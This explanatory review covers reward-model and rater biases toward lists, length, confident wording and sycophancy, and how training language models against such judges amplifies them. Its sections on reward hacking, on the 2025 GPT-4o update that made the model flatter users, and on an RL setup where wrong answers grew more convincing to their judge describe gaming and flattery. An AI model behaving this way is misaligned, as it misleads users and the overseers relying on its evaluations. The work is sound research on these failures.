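A defender of the raters could reply that these preferences are reasonable. People who know their subject usually sound surer than people who don't, and a long, well-organised text often reflects more thought. A rater who has two minutes and can't check every claim may choose better by relying on these cues than by trying to follow the reasoning.

On the multiple-choice questions in *Relying on the Unreliable*, language models were right 53% of the time when they expressed certainty and 32% when they hedged. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time. A rater who didn't know the subject but marked down hedged answers would have chosen the right answer more often than by chance. Part of the penalty for hedging in the datasets may therefore reflect the lower accuracy of hedged answers.

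A cue such as good organisation helps a rater only while strong arguments have it more often than weak ones. Suppose residents write to the council, and 70% of the strong arguments are well organised compared with 40% of the weak ones. When a rater compares a strong argument with a weak one and only one of them is well organised, it is the strong one 78% of the time (0.42 / 0.54). Now suppose everyone uses an assistant that makes 95% of texts well organised, whatever their merit. The two arguments then differ in organisation in fewer than one pair in ten, and in those pairs the well-organised argument is the strong one half of the time.

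Raters who judge by organisation do worse if only the people with weak arguments use the assistant. Weak arguments are then well organised 95% of the time and strong ones 70%, so when only one argument in a pair is well organised, a rater who picks it is right only about 11% of the time.

Preference tuning can make organisation a less reliable sign of good reasoning, because it rewards a model for organisation whenever raters do, even if the reasoning hasn't improved. Organisation would remain a useful sign if the model learned to organise only arguments with good reasons, but labels based on organisation give it no incentive to do so. Raters may have been right to favour organised arguments among the texts they saw, but a judge trained on their labels could learn to do the same and continue after models have made organisation common.

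Hosking and colleagues instructed the model to write in a particular tone, so the tone was no longer a cue to how accurate the text was likely to be. The authoritative texts contained more factual errors than the cautious ones, probably in part because the cautious texts tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong.

People can recover from a misleading cue, but not always fully. *Relying on the Unreliable* describes a game in which participants decided whether to trust an AI agent's answers about obscure capital cities. They gained a point for relying on a right answer and lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and they saw the result after each of 50 rounds. If the agent always sounded certain when it was right and hedged when it was wrong, participants made the right decision 97% of the time.

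A separate group saw five confident but wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. They made the right decision 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% in the later ones, although the agent's wording was reliable by then. Participants who instead saw five hedged but correct answers were right 66% of the time in the early rounds and 98% afterwards. Each version of the game had only about 25 participants, but the difference suggests that an agent's misplaced confidence affects people's decisions for longer than its misplaced doubt.

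Raters of arguments have less chance to learn, because nobody tells them after each choice which argument was better. A rater who has come to trust a confident tone may never find out that it is no longer a useful guide to which argument is better.

### Persuading readers and winning debates

If polish is now a poor guide to reasoning, the debaters readers find most persuasive should not always have the strongest arguments. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compared two rankings of 22 debaters. Thirteen were computer science students, and nine were versions of GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, some of which used several cooperating agents or retrieved examples from a collection of political arguments. The 192 debates were about healthcare, immigration and welfare in Britain.

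One ranking came from the debate results. A debater lost by conceding the opponent's original claim or withdrawing their own. For the other ranking, 3,234 crowd-workers read pairs of four-turn excerpts and chose the one in which the first speaker was more persuasive. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each set of results.

Readers ranked all nine models as more persuasive than all 13 students. In the ranking by results, a student came first and students took five of the top ten places, although readers had ranked the winning student 15th. About 88 of the 231 pairs of debaters (38%) were in opposite orders in the two rankings. For unrelated rankings it would be about half, so persuasiveness and success were related, but not closely.

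Robinson and colleagues call the ranking by results "logical", and conclude that rhetorical polish doesn't reliably produce sound arguments. But the ranking is a doubtful measure of merit, because each model decided for itself whether to concede. A stubborn debater with poor reasons could beat a fair-minded one that admitted a good point. The researchers also didn't test whether the differences between the rankings could be due to chance. An independent panel that judged how well each debater's reasons supported the conclusion would give a better comparison.

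For all three models, the version that combined several agents with retrieval ranked higher with readers but lower in results than the model alone. GPT-4o alone came third with readers and fourth in results, while its enhanced version came first with readers and 13th in results. The enhanced versions may have done worse because they conceded more readily rather than because their reasoning was weaker, but whatever readers liked about them did not help them win.

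## How reward models exaggerate weak patterns in their data

Most patterns that researchers have found in preference labels are weak. In the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues analysed, no single feature moved the raters' choices by more than about 6 percentage points. Yet some reward models pick the text with bold type or a list about nine times in ten when little else differs. Part of this difference is arithmetic and would occur even with perfect training.

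### How a tendency becomes a rule

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the pairs used to train four reward models. When one text in a pair was a list and the other was not, the label favoured the list 65.5% of the time. Suppose that a reward model's score depended on this feature alone. Under the Bradley–Terry model, training would give a list w points, where

σ(w) = 0.655, so w = ln(0.655 / 0.345) ≈ 0.64

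This fit is exactly right, because it predicts that labels will favour the list in 65.5% of such pairs. But if the argument for closing Market Street is written once as prose and once as a list, the list scores 0.64 points higher, and the higher score wins. The same thing happens with every other argument, so lists are favoured in 65.5% of the labels but win 100% of the model's comparisons.

A tendency of 51% would also produce a skew of 100%, since ln(0.51 / 0.49) is still above zero. Skew shows which way a score leans, but not how far. An experimenter could measure how far by averaging the predicted probabilities, σ(score gap), over the same pairs. In this example the average would be 65.5%, which would show that the model had fitted its labels well. Bharadwaj and colleagues define both quantities but report only the skew, so some of the preference they measured may come from forced choice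 rather than a badly fitted model.

In practice, rewriting a text also changes other things that affect its score. If these accidental changes shift the score gap by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points, the list wins about 63% of the time. With a standard deviation of 1 point it wins 74% of the time, and with half a point, 90%. The list's win rate approaches 100% as the experimenter isolates the feature better.

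A majority vote among human raters has a similar but weaker effect. If each of three raters independently has a 65.5% chance of picking the list, the majority will pick it 72.5% of the time. The human majority votes would therefore have a skew of 72.5%, while a reward model with exactly the same tendency as the individual raters would have a skew of 100%.

Forced choice also matters outside experiments. When a developer keeps the higher-scoring of two answers, a preference that adds a fraction of a point can decide every close comparison.

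### Why a list gets credit for good reasons

The 65.5% figure could arise even if no rater liked lists. Suppose raters care only about reasons and pick the better-supported argument 90% of the time. Suppose also that one argument in every training pair is a list, and that the list has the better reasons in 70% of pairs, perhaps because careful writers organise their points. Raters would then pick the list 66% of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1).

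What a reward model learns from these labels depends on how well it can recognise good reasons. A list is easy to detect, whereas support for a conclusion is not. Say the model's reading of which argument has more merit is right 75% of the time, whichever argument is the list. When that reading favours the list, the list wins 80% of the labels. When the reading favours the prose, the list still wins 45%. Training then has to satisfy two equations:

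points for list + points for merit reading = ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39

points for list − points for merit reading = ln(0.45 / 0.55) = −0.20

The solution is 0.59 points for being a list and 0.79 for the merit reading. Repeating the calculation for other levels of accuracy gives:

| How often the model reads merit correctly | Points for being a list | Points for the merit reading |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (chance) | 0.66 | 0 |
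| 75% | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.41 | 1.43 |
| 100% | 0 | 2.20 |

A model that judges merit correctly three times in four gives a list nearly as many extra points as a model that can't judge merit at all. On the training pairs, these points help the model predict which argument is better, because its judgment of merit is unreliable. They become an error when someone turns an argument into a list without improving its reasons, as experimenters do to make counterfactual pairs.

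In the 75% case, the merit reading outweighs the layout, so the list format determines the choice only when the arguments seem equally good. Counterfactual pairs are all designed to meet that condition. A high skew therefore doesn't show that a judge would choose a weak argument in a list over a strong one in prose. But the points for different features add up, so two features worth 0.59 each would together outweigh the merit reading.

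### Five features and four reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models with people on length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (here, agreeing with the user). For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions and rewrote its answers by the RATE method. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from real users of Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy questions expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. The vagueness questions were about research on language processing. Nobody had to weigh one argument against another, although answers to the opinion questions are probably close to arguments.

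The four reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, were all trained on Skywork, a collection of preference data. Their picks differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs, averaged over the five features.

| Feature | Training labels favour the text with it | Reward models pick it | Human majority picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| List structure | 65.5% | 89.5% | About as often as the models |
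| Jargon | 54.4% | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Length | Not given as a percentage | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Vagueness | Not given as a percentage | About 61% | Less often than the models |
| Sycophancy | Not given as a percentage | Less often than people | About 50% |

Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that training magnifies subtle patterns in the data, partly because of correlations they measured on the test pairs. The average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people. Having to choose one text from each pair also affects this comparison. For a feature that a text either has or lacks, with each version listed first half of the time, the correlation is 2p − 1, where p is the share of pairs in which the version with the feature wins. If the labels favor that version in 65.5% of pairs, their correlation with the feature is 0.31.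 A model that has fitted those labels exactly chooses that version every time, so the correlation for its choices is 1.0.

A more serious problem is that the people in this comparison didn't label the training data. The reward models could disagree with them without exaggerating anything, if the training labels reflected different tastes. Showing exaggeration requires comparing the models with their own training labels, and the result of that comparison depends on the feature.

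The preference for structure fits the explanation best, since the models picked lists more often than lists were labeled better. But human raters judging the same pairs picked lists about as often as the models did.

The models' preference for jargon was no stronger than the labels'. The large gap was between the labels, which slightly favoured jargon, and the raters, who mostly rejected it.

The result for length is harder to explain. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that the correlation between length and preference was about the same in the training labels as among their raters, who usually picked the shorter text. If so, the labels contained no preference for length that training could have exaggerated. The models may have had this preference before they were trained on the labels, or they may have responded to information that GPT-4o added when it lengthened the answers.

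The study also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as prompted judges. They differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also picked the more sycophantic answer about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The analysis of training data covers only Skywork, so it doesn't explain these preferences.

### Who labelled the Skywork data

Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the Skywork labels as the choices of human annotators. Most of them are not. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, state where the labels for each part of the collection came from:

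| Part of the collection | Pairs | Share | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four datasets) | 59,539 | 72.6% | ArmoRM, another reward model |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10.4% | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 8.8% | People |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8.2% | Listed as people |

Even the 17% listed as human overstates the role of human taste. Liu and colleagues set the preferences in WildGuardMix by rule, favoring a refusal over a helpful reply if the request is harmful and the helpful reply if it is harmless. Only HelpSteer2's preferences came from people rating the answers, and they scored each answer for helpfulness instead of choosing between two. The four reward models used version 0.2 of the collection, whose proportions may differ slightly.

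If the 2,500 pairs were a random sample, only about 220 came from HelpSteer2, so the 65.5% preference for lists mostly reflects ArmoRM's choices. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested ArmoRM on 200 pairs of answers that were identical except that one had its list formatting removed. ArmoRM picked the list 50.5% of the time, so it had no preference. Lists may therefore have won in the Skywork data largely because they appeared in answers that ArmoRM scored highly for other reasons, as in the worked example. This evidence is only suggestive, because half of the Magpie pairs are about mathematics, while the test used ordinary chat requests.

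The Skywork analysis therefore shows, at most, that one generation of reward models exaggerated patterns in labels that came mainly from other models. It can't show that reward models exaggerate the tastes of human raters.

### Removing and planting a format

Zhang and colleagues compare labels and scores more directly. They counted six features in a dataset of 700,000 preference pairs and tested FsfairX, a reward model trained on it. For each feature, the test used 200 answers that had it and copies without it. The labels' tendency in the table is an estimate for pairs in which only one text has the feature. It is calculated as if the feature appeared independently in each text. Two answers to the same request are probably more alike than that, and if so, the true tendencies are somewhat further from 50%.

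| Feature | In preferred texts | In rejected texts | Estimated tendency of the labels | FsfairX picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 2.40% | 1.74% | 58% | 95.5% |
| List | 14.99% | 10.77% | 59% | 68.5% |
| Link | 2.15% | 1.89% | 53% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative tone | 5.58% | 5.19% | 52% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation mark | 15.41% | 15.93% | 49% | 28.5% |
| Emoji | 0.49% | 0.61% | 45% | 15.0% |

For every feature, the reward model leaned the same way as the labels but further from 50%. Forced choice could explain this for bold type, because removing the formatting changes little else. It explains the result for exclamation marks less convincingly. A 49% preference rate corresponds to a difference of only 0.04 points, which accidental differences between the texts should outweigh, yet the model chose against exclamation marks more than 70% of the time. Perhaps the model associated them with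 some other feature of the losing texts, or already scored them lower before preference training began.

The implicit reward score of Zephyr, a model tuned by DPO on different data, also failed to match its training data on two features. Lists were more common in the preferred training texts than in the rejected ones (34.5% and 27.9%), but the score didn't favour them. Exclamation marks were slightly less common in the preferred texts, but the score favoured texts with them 72% of the time. Zhang and colleagues call Zephyr's results consistent with its training data, but the result for exclamation marks isn't.

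Stronger evidence about the cause comes from reward models that the researchers trained, starting from an instruction-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The training pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4. When trained on all the pairs, the reward model preferred responses with bold type 89.0% of the time and responses with lists 92.5% of the time. When the researchers deleted every pair containing either format, the figures fell to 49.0% and 52.5%. The starting model was the same, so the pairs with formatting must have caused most of the preference. But the deletion removed 57% of the data, and accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell by roughly 4 to 8 points in each category.

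Next, Zhang and colleagues put a format back. They added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer had the format and the rejected answer was the same text without it. They trained a separate model for each amount of bold type or lists:

| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Picks bold type | Picks lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
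| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

The smallest amount, at most about 100 pairs, was enough to create a clear preference for lists. The 57.5% for bold type without any planted pairs is less informative. Zhang and colleagues treat it as a bias that survived the filtering, but with 200 test pairs it is at the edge of what chance would produce, and their other filtered model scored 49.0%.

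This experiment is good evidence that preference data can cause a format bias, because the models differed only in the planted pairs. It is weaker evidence that reward models exaggerate weak patterns, because the planted pattern was rare but strong. All of the planted pairs favoured the format, and the filter had already removed any that might have favoured plain text. A reward model that fitted those labels perfectly would always pick lists, so a rate of 77.5% understates the pattern. A test of exaggeration would use many planted pairs in which the label favours the list only 55 or 65% of the time, and compare that share with the average probability the model predicts.

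### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

If a reward model scores texts higher for a feature when it should be scoring their quality, training it on new pairs might correct this. Adding such pairs is called counterfactual data augmentation. Bharadwaj and colleagues started with training pairs in which neither text had the feature, then used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected text and left the preferred text unchanged. For the Market Street arguments, this would mean adding jargon to the weaker argument and still labeling it as rejected. The researchers created 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, added some ordinary pairs to the sets for structure and jargon, and trained the reward models further on each set.

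Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. The change in miscalibration varied widely between features. Changes below are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
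| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| List structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Jargon and vagueness account for all of the average improvement. Agreement with people fell slightly on structure and sycophancy, though both changes could easily be due to chance.

The direction of these changes makes sense, however, because the feature appears only in the losing text of the new pairs, so training lowers the score of any text that has it. The model learns that the feature is bad rather than irrelevant. This penalty happened to work for jargon, which the models now picked about 22% of the time, close to the human figure, but not for lists, because people liked them in these answers and the models had already matched that preference.

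Retraining also provides little evidence of where a preference came from. A few hundred pairs can change a reward model's preferences, but they could do this whether the original preference came from the Skywork labels or from the model's earlier training.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, add two kinds of training pairs to teach the reward model to ignore length rather than penalize it. One kind has the same content at different lengths, and the other has different content at about the same length. When both texts are equally long, length affects their scores equally, so training can fit the label only by changing how the model scores content. They report that this reduced length bias and that a language model trained with the new reward model wrote more concisely.

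### Corrections that go too far

Developers of recent reward models have curated their data to prevent a preference for long answers. *One Bias After Another* tested whether this worked, using school mathematics problems. For each problem, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B write a right solution, averaging 171 words, and a wrong one, averaging 184. The same model then padded the right solution to an average of 477 words. An unbiased reward model should prefer the right solution to the wrong one just as often after the padding as before.

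| Reward model | Picks the right solution when it is concise | Picks the right solution when it is padded |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

DeBERTa, the oldest model, couldn't distinguish right solutions from wrong ones when they were of similar length, but usually chose the right one when it was much longer. The four newer models did worse when the right solution was padded. The Allen Institute's model chose the wrong solution in 18.8% of comparisons with a concise right one and 43.8% of comparisons with a padded one. Every model still chose the right solution more than half the time.

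The researchers attribute the reversal to the effort to remove length bias. That is plausible, but they didn't train the same model with and without curated data, and DeBERTa differs from the newer models in many other ways. The padding may also have made some solutions confusing or introduced mistakes. On RewardBench 2, a broader test, the newer models still tended to score longer answers higher, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. They may have learned to penalise padding in particular, even when the alternative is wrong.

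The same study shows how easily a reward model's score can depend on length. The researchers averaged a model's internal state over padded solutions and over concise ones, and took the difference between the averages as a direction, p, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from the state h that the model converts into a score:

corrected state = h − (p · h) p

This raised the Allen Institute model's accuracy on padded solutions from 56.2% to 75.5% and lowered DeBERTa's from 83.7% to 46.6%, close to its accuracy on concise solutions. Accuracy on concise solutions changed by less than 4 points in every model. Much of the preference, in either direction, therefore depended on one simple signal. Undeserved credit for a feature is harder to remove the more closely that feature is tied to quality. The method failed on sycophancy, where it couldn't reduce agreement with a user's wrong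 suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. OffsetBias-RM is a version of FsfairX retrained on data designed to reduce several biases, but not formatting bias. Zhang and colleagues found that its preference for bold type fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, while its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84.0%. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found a similar trade-off in reinforcement learning. A penalty on length made a language model's answers shorter, but it also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

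Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a successful correction, an overcorrection and a shift to another bias can all produce identical results on the data used to test the reward model, even if the tester knows the true reward for every text. The three outcomes differ only on the texts that a language model writes after it is trained against the corrected scores.

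## What happens when a model is trained on verdicts about arguments

A biased judge has limited influence while people use it only to compare existing texts. Once its verdicts are used as rewards to train a language model that writes arguments (the writer), they also affect what that model writes. The writer may pick up a habit because the judge rewards it. The judge may also change and come to favour that habit more strongly. The writer can change even if the judge doesn't, and there is much better evidence that writers change than that judges do.

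### How a preference becomes a habit

Suppose a writer produces eight arguments for closing Market Street. Two say the town must close it, six say closing it would be sensible, and all eight give equally good reasons. If the judge gives slightly higher scores to firmer wording, the two firm arguments will tend to score above the group's average, and training will make such wording more likely. The next group might contain three firm arguments, and a later one seven. Once all eight are equally firm, comparing them doesn't strengthen or reverse the habit.

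In the earlier worked example, a reward model that judged merit correctly three times in four gave arguments with lists 0.59 extra points. Suppose a writer initially uses lists in 10% of its arguments, and β, the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model, is 0.1. If the arguments are otherwise equally good, the formula for a tuned model's probabilities implies that full optimisation multiplies the odds of a list by e^(0.59/0.1), or about 365. The share of arguments with lists then rises from 10% to about 98%.

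Merit still affected the verdict more than layout did in that example, but the writer can benefit from layout by putting its strong arguments in lists too.

### How much of the reward came from length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured this effect for length in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained language models with 7 billion parameters against reward models for three datasets, none of them specifically of arguments: WebGPT (long answers to open questions), Stack (answers to technical questions) and RLCD (conversations).

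To separate the effect of length from other effects, they sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide. They measured how much the average reward rose after training within each band, then averaged these gains, weighting each band by its number of answers. Dividing the result by the total gain gives the share of the gain that longer answers don't explain.

| Data | Average length before training | Average length after | Share of the reward gain not due to length |
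|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 tokens | 230 tokens | 2.0% |
| RLCD | 59 tokens | 94 tokens | 27.2% |
| Stack | 203 tokens | 257 tokens | 53.4% |

The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training fell into the same length bands. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, answers averaged 120 tokens and the share of the gain not explained by length was 15.1%, so length still accounted for most of the gain.

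Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they were to a target length. Simulated annotators, built from OpenAI's models, preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD. Ordinary training with the reward model had achieved 58% and 63%.

These annotators may have preferred longer answers, but that doesn't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, the model trained only for length gave answers averaging 118 tokens, about half as long as those from ordinary training, and did nearly as well. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting model kept the trained model from padding or repeating itself, so it reached the target length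 by describing things more fully.

Adjusting the reinforcement learning, for example by strengthening the drift penalty, often produced shorter answers than ordinary training did, but they were still longer than the starting model's. Balancing the Stack preference data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones reduced length further. The trained writer then averaged 148 tokens, below its starting length, and annotators preferred its answers to those from ordinary training 57% of the time. On WebGPT, however, the reward model trained on balanced data predicted labels barely better than chance. The reward model stayed fixed while the writer trained in these experiments, so answers grew longer without any change in the judge.

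### The GPT-4o update of 2025

Users can supply the verdicts too. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage anger and impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

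This is a plausible case of a model learning what its raters like, but it isn't an experiment. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, and OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with a version trained without the user ratings. Sycophancy also affects which conclusion a reply supports, so the case is only indirect evidence about style.

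OpenAI's reasons for releasing the update are relevant to any training of this kind. Its internal tests mostly looked good, but no pre-release test tracked sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures in such trials, so the trial relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the training. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, and OpenAI later said it should have paid them more attention.

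### Errors that became more convincing

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that researchers often can't tell whether sycophancy grows because of the learned reward, the training algorithm or an interaction between them. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), Zhou separated reward from algorithm in a different setting, school mathematics. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each problem and judged them without seeing the correct answer. Zhou then used DPO to train it to favour the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou told the model to answer without extended reasoning, which kept its accuracy low.

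Over two rounds, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou kept the algorithm and data but rewarded answers that matched the correct one, the judge's acceptance rate did not inflate and accuracy rose by 3 percentage points. The reward was therefore responsible for the inflation, not the algorithm alone.

Zhou also kept a copy of the judge from before training. On a sample of 128 problems, this copy accepted 65% of the wrong answers before the writer was trained and 89% afterwards. Llama and Gemma, which took no part in the training, also accepted more wrong answers, with Llama's rate rising from 48% to 57% and Gemma's from 76% to 92%. The accepted wrong answers had become shorter, so the writer wasn't simply padding them. They had a tidy structure but wrong arithmetic.

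Choosing answers by a judge's verdict can have this effect even without training. In a coding test, Zhou had a model write 16 programs for each problem and kept one that its judge accepted, if there was one. As the number of candidates rose from one to 16, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the share of chosen programs that worked grew from 20 to 59 percentage points, while the share that worked hardly changed.

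In mathematics, a judge that had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the writer's accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the prompt merely told it to recompute. This remedy doesn't transfer easily to Market Street. A judge could commit to a conclusion before reading the arguments, but if it then rewarded whichever argument agreed with that conclusion, it would be judging the conclusion instead of the reasons.

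### A model that judged its own moral arguments

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on verdicts about actual arguments. They hoped that rewarding good arguments about moral dilemmas would also improve the model's moral judgment. They started with the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-4 4B.

A larger Gemma model first extracted 185 dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. It also translated each into logical statements. A logic solver then checked that a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both, so that the writer couldn't win with an easy compromise. The 156 dilemmas that passed each appeared with five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism or care ethics, which made 780 prompts. For each prompt, training worked as follows:

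1. The model wrote eight arguments from the assigned framework.
2. The same model compared all 28 pairs in both orders, giving 56 verdicts.
3. If the two verdicts on a pair favoured different arguments, the pair counted as a tie.
4. A statistical model turned the wins and ties into a strength for each argument.
5. The researchers subtracted a penalty for length.
6. Training made arguments with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

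The judge always used the writer's current weights, so every update to the writer changed the judge too. Its prompt contained a list of 15 aspects of argument quality and an instruction to ignore length and style beyond what those aspects required. Several of the aspects concern presentation, including clarity, emotional appeal and success in persuading the audience, so the judge was designed to reward some qualities other than merit.

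The Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for a tie, so the researchers used an extension called the Rao–Kupper model. For arguments with strengths sᵢ and sⱼ:

P(i beats j) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + ν e^(sⱼ))

P(tie) = 1 − P(i beats j) − P(j beats i)

The parameter ν is greater than 1, and larger values make ties more likely. If ν were 1, the formula would reduce to Bradley–Terry, which doesn't allow ties. With ν = 2, two equally strong arguments each win a third of the time, and they tie a third of the time. If one is stronger by 1 point, it wins 57.6% of the time, loses 15.5% and ties 26.9%. A tie is therefore evidence that two arguments are close in strength, and fitting the model moves their scores closer together. The researchers also pulled all scores toward a neutral value, because an argument that won every comparison would otherwise have no finite score.

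The reward was then:

reward = strength − 0.30 × (length − group's average length) / group's standard deviation of length

The penalty took 0.30 points from an argument one standard deviation longer than its group's average. The judge's verdicts had favoured longer arguments, and the penalty nearly removed that preference. Yet the arguments grew from an average of 780 words to 1,078 during training. If all eight arguments in a group become 300 words longer, none of them loses any points, so the penalty could not stop them from growing together. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues regard the growth as a by-product of the new style. Training adjusted only the visible argument, and the model's hidden reasoning shrank from 392 to 265 words.

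### What the reward did to the wording

The use of "must" and "should" in the arguments rose by 1.01 standard deviations from the first pass through the dilemmas to the second. No other feature of the wording was more strongly associated with the reward, although the association was modest (+0.12 per standard deviation). Longer arguments have more room for these words, and the rise was only 0.26 standard deviations after adjusting for length.

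Words such as "because", "though" and "even if" became rarer, while "thus" and similar words became more common. Sentences got shorter, and bullet points and bold type replaced headings and numbered lists. An early argument about Market Street might read, "The town should close the street because most of its trade comes from people on foot, even if some drivers will shop elsewhere." A later one might read, "Most of the trade comes from people on foot. Thus the town must close the street." The later version sounds more certain and drops the point about drivers, so this kind of change can affect content as well as presentation. But "can", "may" and "might" also became more common, so the model didn't simply stop hedging.

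The reward appears to have driven much of this change. In the main run and two variants, 58 features changed in the same direction. Half of them were reliably associated with the reward, and 82% of those moved in the direction it favoured. Bullet points were one exception, becoming more common although the reward slightly disfavoured them. The variant trained on invented dilemmas learned most of the same style, so the prose of the novels was not the main source of the style.

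It is harder to say whether the judge was biased toward this wording. The writer's instructions were to make a clear recommendation, and arguments with more "must" and "should" may have done so better. The analysis compared different arguments within a group, so it can't isolate the effect of wording as counterfactual pairs can. No people rated the arguments either.

On the model's own arguments, the judge's overall verdicts correlated most strongly with its verdicts on dialectic (0.94), followed by logic (0.68) and rhetoric (0.53). This suggests that the judge wasn't just rewarding what it recognised as rhetoric. But if it mistook firm wording for sound reasoning, its preference for firm wording would show up in its verdicts on logic or dialectic.

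### More decisive but less accurate

The researchers then tested the model on moral questions outside its training data. In MoralChoice the model chooses between two actions, in ELEPHANT it responds to requests for advice, and in MORABLES it picks which of five morals fits a fable.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Choice changes with the order of the options, ambiguous MoralChoice dilemmas | 14.3% | 6.6% |
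| Indirect advice, scored by the model itself | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with each party when that party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing, scored by the model itself | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chooses the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more direct and consistent, but its judgment didn't improve. Its accuracy on fables fell by 3.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 4.8. The size of the rise in framing acceptance is less certain, because each version of the model scored its own replies. Framing acceptance also rose when a fixed judge, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma-4, scored the replies, from 54.3% to 58.6%.

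De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts accepts the premises in the prompt because that is the quickest way to reach one, but they haven't tested this explanation. The gain in consistency also didn't require training, since four selected examples in the prompt were enough to reduce order-dependent choices to 2.1%. Less dependence on order is therefore weak evidence that training on arguments has taught a model to reason better.

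### What happened to the judge

The researchers tested the judge on the same 15,000 pairs of crowd-written arguments before and after training. On the 6,433 pairs that both versions resolved, the judge agreed with people 82.4% of the time before training and 82.2% afterwards. But the share of pairs it left unresolved rose from 33.5% to 47.3%. Flips rose from 29.9% to 38.5% of all pairs, and explicit ties from 3.6% to 8.8%.

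A learned bias toward certain content or style should make the judge choose different winners. If the judge instead lost resolution, the ability to tell close arguments apart, it should have fewer stable winners but not favour any kind of text. The figures fit a loss of resolution better. The 95% interval for the difference in agreement is −0.5 to +0.1 points, which for paired data is narrow enough to imply that the two versions picked different winners on only about 1 or 2% of the pairs they both resolved.

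As a rough estimate from the totals, the judge resolved about 9,975 pairs before training and 7,905 afterwards. It stopped resolving about 3,540 pairs and began to resolve about 1,470 others. The pairs it stopped resolving were harder than those it continued to resolve, but its earlier verdicts on them had still been informative, matching people's about 71% of the time.

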